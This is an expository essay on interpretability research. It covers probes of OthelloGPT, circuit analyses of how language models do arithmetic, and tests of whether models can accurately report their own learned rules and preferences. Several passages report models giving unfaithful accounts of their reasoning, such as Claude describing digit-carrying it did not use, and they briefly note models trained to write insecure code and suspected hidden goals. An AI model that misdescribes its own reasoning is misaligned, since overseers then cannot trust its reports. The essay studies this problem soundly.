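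Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong categories. When the probes predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, they were right up to 99.6% of the time. This makes sense, because the rules are the same for both players and the network can use one set of computations for either. Nanda and colleagues could also change the board with simple addition. If $v$ is the probe's direction for "mine" on some square, they replaced the activations $x$ with

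$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. They compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. The average was 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it.

So the network's predictions depend on the information it carries about the board. The finding isn't limited to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

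### One board, many rules

A 2024 analysis found that the network seems to work out the board by applying many separate local rules. It has only eight layers, so it can't replay up to 60 moves one at a time and turn over the trapped discs after each, as a person would. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. One neuron implements roughly this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

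This heuristic ignores whose discs are on B4 and C4 and doesn't check D4 at all, so it is sometimes wrong, and the rest of the network then has to outweigh it. It also covers only four squares in a single line, so other parts of the board need their own rules.

Singh and colleagues tried to find out how much of the network works like this. They used decision trees to predict a neuron's activation from the answers to up to four simple questions about the board, such as whether a certain square is empty. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation.

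They then tested the rules by ablation. A square can be a legal move for several reasons, such as a diagonal line or a row. For each square, they picked one such pattern, ablated the neurons that seemed to detect it, and checked whether the network still predicted the move. As a control, they did the same in positions where a different pattern made the move legal. Excluding squares near the centre, the ablation cut the move's probability to almost zero in 7.7% of the positions with the chosen pattern, but in only 0.76% of the control positions. The tenfold difference suggests that the rules are real. But in most positions the probability didn't fall that far, so the network must have other ways of finding the move.

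A network can use local rules and still represent the board, though some people take the rules as evidence that it doesn't. The rules describe how the network fills in the board and then finds moves on it, while the probes and interventions show that it represents the board between those two stages. Similarly, a weather map can combine hundreds of crude local estimates and still be one map that forecasters use.

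It's not even clear that a large set of local rules is different from an algorithm. If a programmer wrote a loop that checked every line on the board and then ran all the checks at once, an observer would see only hundreds of small, unrelated tests. What matters more is whether the rules cover every case. In this network they apparently don't quite. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% near the end. (This doesn't contradict the error rate of 0.01%, which counts only the network's top choice.)

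The network may not always rely on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, it often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them may be legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough. But changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions at that stage, so it probably uses both the board and a simpler rule.

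The training data also matter. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues describe a test that Vafa and others ran on a network of this kind. Different openings can lead to the same board, after which the same moves should be legal. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The network trained on random games didn't have this problem.

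The network trained on random games does fairly well by the standard that an answer must rest on the right features. The arrangement of the discs makes a move legal, and the network's predictions depend on a record of that arrangement. But a faulty rule for one part of the board could make its answers there unsafe while hardly affecting its overall error rate.

### What these methods can miss

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seemed the obvious categories for Othello, and anyone who stopped after the first linear probes would have concluded that the network had no simple record of the board. A probe can find only what a researcher thinks to look for. Paired inputs have the same limitation, so looking inside the network doesn't remove it.

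Interventions don't fully settle what an activation represents. Šekrst and Geld give the example of an activation that appears whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might represent Texas, those three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. If replacing it with an activation for California produces "Sacramento", that favours the Texas interpretation, but in other cases the interpretations could be harder to separate.

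Ablation can also miss components that matter, because others may compensate for the loss. Suppose two parts of a network each count the presses, and either is enough to produce the answer. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so an engineer who tested them separately would conclude that neither was involved. She would have to remove both at once to see their effect. Nanda and colleagues found that they had to alter several layers to change the Othello network's predictions, and they suggest this kind of self-repair as one possible reason. Another is that later layers could still use unaltered information from earlier ones.

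An ablation that has an effect is therefore much more informative than one that doesn't. Redundancy also casts doubt on the idea that an output has a single set of grounds. If both counts were active and either would have been enough, the output was probably based on both, just as a person can believe something for two independent reasons.

### Is there only one explanation?

A more serious problem is that many different circuits can reproduce the same network's answers. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1. This function, called *exclusive or*, is the light-switch task for strings of two symbols. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly.

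They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps. For example, the light is on if there was at least one press but not two. Equivalently, it is on if there was a first press without a second or a second without a first. These two descriptions use different intermediate steps. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations that fitted its activations, for a total of 45,543.

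As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues admit that language models are very different from these small networks, but they argue that anyone who thinks the problem of multiple interpretations disappears in larger models should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s.

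Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit always has more than one interpretation, because an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction. For example, "it counts the presses" and "it adds these activations and takes the remainder" can both be true of the same circuit. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level of abstraction fixed and looked for explanations that conflict.

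They also discuss whether this matters. If the purpose of an explanation is to predict or control a network, several may do equally well. That doesn't help someone who wants to know the grounds of an answer, since the grounds are what actually caused it. But the conflicting explanations may agree on the important points. All 85 circuits use both inputs, because no circuit that ignored one of them could be right every time. They differ in the steps in between, which matter less than whether the network relies on the presses or on a blank.

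When a cue is present, two circuits can match a network perfectly while computing different things. On a file with blanks after every "on" string, for example, one circuit might count presses while the other looks for blanks. Running both on strings without the blanks would show the difference. The support for a claim that a circuit explains a network therefore depends on the range of inputs tested.

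### Activations put into words

Tracing circuits takes a lot of human effort, so a tool that could describe an activation in English would be convenient. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders* for this purpose. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation $h$ into a short description. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the original activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared error $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. According to Šekrst and Geld, the reconstructions capture about 60–80% of the variation in the activations of several Claude models.

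Šekrst and Geld argue that this score shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and its purpose is to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one that led to much the same reconstruction, would hardly change the score. Similarly, the description "three presses, which the network has counted" could identify an activation perfectly even if the network had checked for a blank instead of counting the presses.

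The wording of a description can make a difference. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", and the description of its activations mentioned this. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the activation from each version, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The intervention, rather than the reconstruction score, is good evidence that the activation affected the choice of rhyme.

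The argument doesn't show that the descriptions are usually wrong, and Anthropic's researchers had already recommended treating them as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that other checks are hardest to find where people most want the tool, such as when they suspect a model has a hidden goal. They suggest a partial remedy, based on the rhyming experiment, in which a researcher edits the claim about what an activation does and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score gives that claim no support. If it changes, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

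## How language models add and subtract

Arithmetic is a good test case because the textbook procedure is well known, so researchers can compare it with what a network does. To add 36 and 59, one adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 tens. To subtract 68 from 226, one borrows a ten to get 16 − 8 = 8, then borrows a hundred to get 11 − 6 = 5, which leaves one hundred and gives 158. A language model that answers directly has to produce the same result in a single forward pass. The models researchers have examined don't seem to work column by column, but there is a dispute about whether their method counts as an algorithm.

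### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model with about 8 billion weights. The model treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so "226 − 68 =" is four tokens. On problems with numbers from 0 to 300, it answered 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions correctly.

They found the circuit by activation patching, swapping in activations from problems with different answers. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, and the later layers work out the answer there. Linear probes could read the right answer with high accuracy only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, but they measured this on problems that the full model gets right, so it doesn't show whether the circuit would also make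 the model's mistakes.

About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough for high faithfulness. When Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem, many of the plots showed simple patterns. Some neurons were active when the answer fell in a certain range, others when a number had a certain remainder or a certain digit in one place, and a few when the two numbers were equal. The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most, and 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation met this standard. The 60% threshold is fairly loose, and the researchers admit that they chose the kinds of rule themselves after looking at the neurons.

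Several such rules apply to 226 − 68. In the first layer, one neuron responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. A neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the tokens in that range. (The model gives every possible next token a score, and the one with the highest score is the most probable.) To see how this can single out one number, suppose that just three rules affect the answer, and that each adds 2 to the score of every number it favours:

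| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | 5 in the tens place | Ends in 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 157 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 168 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 258 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The numbers in the table are invented, and the real model uses far more rules, but the table shows how the model can output 158 even though each rule also favours many wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection of rules a "bag of heuristics". In the terms used here, each rule is a partial heuristic.

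To check that the rules matter, the researchers ablated all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems that the rule covered fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. The model still got most of those covered problems right, which makes sense if several rules support each answer. In another test, the researchers took one problem at a time and ablated neurons from all the rules that applied to it. This did much more damage than ablating the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply.

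They also asked why the model sometimes gets a problem wrong. They compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong, and found that the rule-following neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer on the problems it got wrong. Those problems had more rule-following neurons on average, so a shortage of rules does not seem to explain the errors. Instead, a neuron that should respond to a problem may respond only weakly, or may raise the score of the right token by too little. This explanation is tentative, since the difference and the sample were both small. It is also incomplete, because a right answer loses only if some wrong answer gets a higher score, and they measured only the support for the right one.

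Nikankin and colleagues also examined versions of an older model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different stages of its training. The rules accumulated gradually, and the researchers found no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. But even after training, Pythia answered only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions in this range correctly, so its history may not be a good guide to how a competent model learns.

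### An estimate and a last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph has two main paths. In one, features for rough sizes, such as "something near 36" and "something near 60", lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the other, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

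This works because a rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to determine a sum. If the estimate is $e$ and the last digit is $d$, the answer is the number $s$ with

$$s \equiv d \pmod{10} \quad \text{and} \quad |s - e| < 5.$$

With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the nearest candidates ending in 5 are 85, which is 7 away, and 95, which is 3 away, so the answer is 95. No step carries a 1, because the estimate already includes the extra ten. If the estimate had been 89, the same method would have given 85, which is ten too low.

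If the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, the two partial heuristics together make an exact shortcut. A graph of one sum can't show whether Claude's estimates are always that close. The formula is also idealised, because the feature the researchers labelled "near 92" is active over a range of sums.

The feature for 6 and 9 is an entry in a memorised addition table, like the one children learn at school. The model also uses it when no sum is written out. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement would end, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. In the expression (4 +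 5) × 3, addition features supply the 9 as an intermediate step, and the model then outputs 27.

### Claude's explanation

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a one-word answer to 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced how the model computed the answer in this longer prompt and found the same features for the rough size and the last digit as before.

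Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, who describe carrying, but learns to do arithmetic by being trained to predict the next token. That training doesn't specify a method.

The explanation is right that the model uses the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, but wrong about the tens. An attribution graph captures only part of a model's computation, so it can't completely rule out that Claude also carries a 1 somewhere. But the estimate already accounts for the tens digit, so a carry would be unnecessary. Claude's explanation is a valid proof that the answer is 95, but Claude apparently didn't use it to get the answer, much as Lehrer's lawyer discovers an argument but doesn't rely on it.

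Someone who believed the model's explanation would look for errors in the wrong places. If a model carried digits, its mistakes should be concentrated in sums that require carrying, whereas a model that combines an estimate with a last digit could be off by ten on any sum it estimates poorly. Researchers have tested this on a different model, as part of work on how models represent numbers.

### Numbers on circles

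Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models add two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B, an update of the model that Nikankin and colleagues studied, was right 98% of the time. The two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, were right about 80% of the time.

They found that the models represent a number by its position on several circles at once. On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ has the coordinates

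$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),$$

so counting upwards moves the point round the circle, and it returns to the start after $T$ steps. The main periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-2 circle distinguishes odd numbers from even ones, and the period-10 circle gives the last digit. There is also a straight line along which numbers increase. A circle stretched along a line makes a spiral like a spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole representation a *helix*.

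Adding numbers then amounts to adding angles. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, which puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the same calculation gives 342 degrees, the position of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the *Clock* algorithm, a name taken from similar work on small networks.

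The period-100 circle could distinguish all the numbers up to 99 by itself, but 94, 95 and 96 are so close together on it that a slight error would give the wrong one. On the smaller circles, neighbouring numbers are far apart. To see why precision matters, Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding numbers along a straight line that fitted GPT-J's activations almost perfectly. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. The large circle gives the approximate size and the small ones give the details, a division much like the one in Claude.

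Researchers tested the helix account in GPT-J by patching, replacing the activations at the equals sign with values calculated from a helix for the sum. The helix has only nine adjustable parts, but in some layers it restored the right answer better than a general-purpose summary of the activations with 27 parts. Removing the helix from the activations for one of the numbers impaired the model's addition about as much as removing those activations entirely.

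Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't find the exact operations that combine the angles, though they suspect the model uses an identity such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$. The helix for the sum also worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in the older models, and they think Llama probably uses other methods too. This weakens their result as an objection to Nikankin and colleagues, whose main evidence comes from a Llama model.

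GPT-J's mistakes support Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, however. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. If the model had been forgetting to carry, most of the answers that were 10 too low should have come from sums whose last digits add up to 10 or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency of this kind. They noticed that the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. Such errors would be expected from a method that gets the last digit right more reliably than the answer's rough size. A bag of rules could also produce them if its rules for the last digit were precise and its rules for the range were imprecise.

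### One adder for several tasks

Some of the best evidence for a unified method comes from questions that don't look like sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. They found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had found that the model arranges the months in a circle in its activations, so it might instead have answered by moving halfway round the circle.

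They showed this by patching activations between the two kinds of question. When they copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied those from the question about August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or occasionally 114. The same happened with days of the week and hours of the day.

Much of the adding depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. When Feucht and colleagues set these to zero, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they kept these 28 and set the layer's other neurons to zero, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum's position on one circle.

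Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* works through 6 + 8. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. The numbers 4, 14, 24 and so on all leave these remainders, so the model needs the larger circles to choose 14. The small circles make the model favour the right answer more strongly over its neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons that distinguish odd sums from even ones, the model gave more probability to those neighbours.

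This account is also incomplete. The researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size before moving the sum around them changed the model's answers, so later layers must draw on other information as well. Goodfire calls its own account "compelling, but incomplete".

The adder is also better than the model's answers suggest. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions when sums went up to 96. When it gave the wrong month, for instance to a question about twenty months after October, Feucht and colleagues recovered the right sum (here 30) in 63% of attempts by patching its activations into an ordinary addition problem. In those cases the model had the sum but failed to turn it into a month. Its accuracy on the task therefore doesn't measure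 how reliably it adds. This is the generality problem again, because the processes that produce the sum and the month have different success rates.

### Networks that learn to carry

Transformers can learn a method much closer to the textbook one. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) trained small networks only on arithmetic. Each digit was a separate token, so the networks received numbers already split into columns, as in school arithmetic.

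An earlier network by Quirke and Barez had one layer and added five-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy. It failed on sums such as 77778 + 22222. In this sum the last column adds up to 10 and each of the others to 9, so the carry passes all the way to the front. The network could pass a carry across two digits but not three or more. It is a real counterpart of the invented adder that fails on long chains of carries, and its failures are easy to miss. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, and to 10 or more 45% of the time, so a carry that starts in the last of five columns and runs through the other four occurs with probability

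$$0.45 \times 0.1^4 = 0.000045,$$

or about once in 22,000 sums. A test on 10,000 random sums would more likely than not contain no examples of it.

A network that writes its answer from left to right has a further difficulty, because it has to work out the whole chain before it writes the first digit. Quirke and colleagues found that networks with two layers can solve this. For each column, such a network records whether the digits add up to 10 or more, which means a definite carry, to exactly 9, which means a possible one, or to less. It then combines these records from right to left. If $s_n$ is the sum of the digits in column $n$, counted from the right, and $c_n$ is the carry out of that column, then

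$$c_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_n \geq 10, \text{ or if } s_n = 9 \text{ and } c_{n-1} = 1, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In 77778 + 22222, the last column sums to 10 and produces a carry. The other columns each sum to 9, so they pass the carry on, and the network correctly starts its answer with 1. Most of the networks were right on more than 99.999% of sums.

Quirke and colleagues added rare cases like this one to the training data, which may explain part of the improvement. They also examined 15 two-layer networks that handle numbers of 5 to 15 digits and found the same steps in all of them. They were searching for those steps, so other descriptions might fit as well, but ablations supported the roles they assigned to the components.

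These networks don't show that a language model could add in this way. Llama takes in 226 as one token rather than as separate digits, so a method that works on sizes and remainders may suit it better. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might differ for models that split numbers into digits.

### Heuristics or an algorithm

Much of the disagreement about language models comes from describing them at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues classified neurons one at a time. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron for addition responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Feucht and colleagues would probably put this neuron in their group with period 5, where it helps compute a position on a circle. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 carries rough information about size, as a large circle does. Neurons that look like a bag of rules when examined one at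 a time can therefore look like a calculation on circles when examined together, much as the Othello network's local rules together produce a representation of the board.

The rules also involve more computation than the word "memorised" suggests. A neuron that responds to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 has to respond to 226 − 68 and 170 − 5 but not to 226 − 168. Its activation depends on the approximate difference between the numbers, so the model has already done some of the subtraction by the time the neuron responds.

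Imperfect accuracy also does not show that a model lacks an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the model's errors with the robustness of a genuine algorithm, but people who know how to carry on paper also make mistakes, and nobody infers from this that they use a bag of heuristics. A network that adds angles with slight errors would likewise get some sums wrong while following an algorithm.

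The two descriptions aren't equivalent for every operation. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and that some of the division neurons favour small sets of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7. It is hard to see how such sets would fit on circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix was better than a general-purpose summary at capturing what GPT-J used for addition and for subtracting 23, but worse for dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5. The most plausible reading is that these models have a fairly unified method for addition, probably with some extra rules, and a looser collection of rules for multiplication and division.

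As with the Othello network, which cases a method covers matters more than how orderly it is. The one-layer network follows steps that are easy to write down, but it fails on long carries, while two rough rules, one estimating the answer and one giving its last digit, can together produce an exact result. A reliabilist would want to know the range of numbers over which each method works, but most of the experiments on language models used numbers below 100 or 300, so they leave this question largely unanswered.

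Someone who insists on the right features should have few objections to any of these methods, since sizes, remainders and digits all have a lasting connection with the answer. An access internalist can fairly object to Claude's answer, because the only reason Claude gave for it described a method it had not used.

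## Whether models can report rules they have learned

Researchers had to trace Claude's internal features to learn that its explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was wrong. A quicker way to check a model's explanations is to train it to follow a known rule and then ask it to state the rule. The model failed completely in an early test of this kind. Later models have done much better, but researchers cannot easily tell whether the correct reports come from the computations they describe.

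### Ten rules that GPT-3 couldn't state

In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They wrote simple rules for labelling strings of five words or digits "True" or "False". One rule labels a string "True" if it contains the word "lizard". The model had to label new strings and, as a separate task, state the rule in its own words.

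A model can label ordinary strings correctly while following some other rule, so Sherburn and colleagues also used strings designed to mislead it. If the rule is that a string must start with "bush", for instance, one of these strings starts with "shrub". They trained GPT-3 further (*fine-tuned* it) on both kinds of string until it labelled at least 95% of each kind correctly for ten of the rules. When they then asked it to state the rules, it got none right in 200 attempts, even though they accepted any rule that described its behaviour well.

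Fine-tuning the model on correct explanations hardly helped. Its accuracy stayed at 0% for seven of the ten rules and rose above 15% for only one. The task shouldn't have been very hard, because a person could probably have worked out most of the rules from the 32 labelled strings in each prompt.

Some of the failures may have occurred just because GPT-3 didn't quite follow the simple rules. In one test, the researchers used strings with added formatting, which they had left out of the training, and the model labelled more than 90% of them correctly for only three of the ten rules. If it relied on a mixture of partial heuristics, no short rule would have described its method exactly.

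GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, did far better without fine-tuning. Given labelled strings in its prompt, it stated the rule correctly 72% of the time for the three rules it applied best, compared with 7% for GPT-3 on its own best three. But this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who read the examples could have found the rule in them. A better test would remove the examples before asking for the rule.

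### Describing a habit without examples

Jan Betley and colleagues ran tests like that in 2025. In one, they fine-tuned language models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one. When asked about their attitude to risk in a new conversation that contained none of these choices, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code, and to get a conversation partner to say a particular word without using it themselves.

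Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated all three experiments to find out how small a change to a model is enough for it to describe its learned behavior. They left the original weights unchanged and trained only *adapters*, which are small sets of added weights. With an adapter in a single layer, the models' descriptions of themselves matched their training in 100% of answers about risk, 85% about code and 56–66% about the word game.

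The researchers could also replace the adapter with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations at one layer. The best vectors did at least as well as the adapters. A vector for risk did little to make a model describe its code as insecure, or the other way round, so these vectors don't seem to switch on a general mechanism for self-description.

A model might correctly report that it prefers risk without drawing on any information about how it makes choices. Suppose a vector pushes the model towards risk in every context. The model will then choose the gamble, and it will also answer "risk" when someone asks whether it prefers risk or safety. A more detailed report would be harder to explain this way.

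### Preferences with numbers

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for such detail. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed in five attributes, and each character had a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. If $w_i$ is the weight for attribute $i$ and $a_i$ is an option's score on it, scaled to a common range, the character prefers the option with the higher value of

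$$U = w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 + w_3a_3 + w_4a_4 + w_5a_5.$$

As an invented example, suppose Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 50 and natural light a weight of −100, and two flats differ only in these. The first scores 0.9 for area and 0.6 for light, so its total is 45 − 60 = −15. The second scores 0.4 and 0.2, so its total is 20 − 20 = 0, and Macbeth takes the smaller, darker flat. Plunkett and colleagues picked the weights at random, so common sense doesn't help in guessing them. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

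The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate how heavily the models weighed each attribute, and in separate conversations asked the models to report these weights. The correlation between the estimated and reported weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. A correlation is 1 if two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. For the original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

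Next, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters, for whom the models had to rely on their existing ideas about what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. Training on reports helped in both cases:

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
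|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people describing their own choices is about 0.80. The models clearly had information about their preferences, but the researchers don't claim that the models introspected, because training on the choices might also have given them a tendency to state the right weights.

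### Faithful and grounded reports

A *faithful* report matches how the model behaves. A *grounded* report is faithful and is also caused by the process it describes. Claude's story about carrying the 1 is neither faithful nor grounded. If a model takes risks and outputs "I take risks", its report is faithful but may or may not be grounded. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds two further conditions for introspection. The internal state must influence the report through processes inside the model, so a model that works out its state from text it has already written doesn't meet this condition. The report must also come from a representation of the internal state as such, and not just translate the state into words.

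To test whether a report depends on an internal state, researchers change the state and see whether the report changes. The main difficulty is that the intervention may change the report by a route that doesn't go through the state. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett named this *causal bypassing* in a 2025 post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. For example, fine-tuning a model on risky choices might make it favor risk and, separately, give it a stored description of itself as risk-seeking. Betley and colleagues had acknowledged that the habit and the report could be "two different effects of the same training data".

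Nisbett and Wilson argued similarly that when people's self-reports are accurate, it is because their general theories happen to fit. Morris and Plunkett think the difference matters in practice because a stored description can't cover every new situation. If a model that took risks with money became cautious when lives were at stake, a stored description would still make it output "I take risks", whereas a grounded report could change with the behaviour.

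This also affects what training on reports can achieve. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models so that their behaviour agrees with their descriptions of it. Training can change either the behaviour or the description. If a model says it counts the presses of a light switch but instead looks for a blank, researchers could train it to report that it looks for a blank, or train it to count. Training it to count could improve its answers as well as make its report more accurate. But this agreement is only faithfulness, and either kind of training could produce it by causal bypassing.

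*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) shows that causal bypassing happens in practice. Tang, Kim and colleagues trained small language models to report simple facts about their own activations, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. Researchers can measure such a value exactly and overwrite it, which is hard to do with a model's taste for risk.

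The reports were accurate on ordinary text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value with a random one during the forward pass and asked the models again. For neurons in the later layers, the reports mostly didn't reflect the new value. The models had apparently learned to predict the usual value from other information, as someone might guess the temperature from the date without looking at a thermometer.

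To fix this, Tang and colleagues also overwrote the value during training and rewarded the model for reporting the replacement. The quantity that training reduced was

$$L = wL_{\text{natural}} + (1-w)L_{\text{replaced}} + \beta L_{\text{drift}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{natural}}$ is the error in reporting natural values, $L_{\text{replaced}}$ is the error in reporting replaced ones, and $L_{\text{drift}}$ penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions, with $w$ and $\beta$ setting the balance between them. After this training, reports matched the replaced values much more closely and remained accurate for natural ones. They were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali after training on English, which supports Morris and Plunkett's claim that grounded reports should generalise better.

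The skill didn't extend to neurons or layers that the training left out, and it falls far short of explaining a decision. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), by Siyuan Song and colleagues, suggests that an efficient way of finding a single neuron's value wouldn't intuitively count as introspection, because the state is too low-level. That seems right, but the experiment still shows that a report of an internal state can be accurate without depending on that state.

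### Privileged access

Another way to test self-knowledge is to compare a model's reports about itself with another model's reports about it. People normally know that they are hungry because they feel it, while others have to infer it from their behaviour. Philosophers call this direct knowledge of one's own mind *privileged access*. If the second model's reports are just as good, the first model may be inferring its own from evidence that outsiders also have.

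In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data about that behaviour. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions also adapted. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its answer and then reporting some property of it, without knowing how it arrives at the answer.

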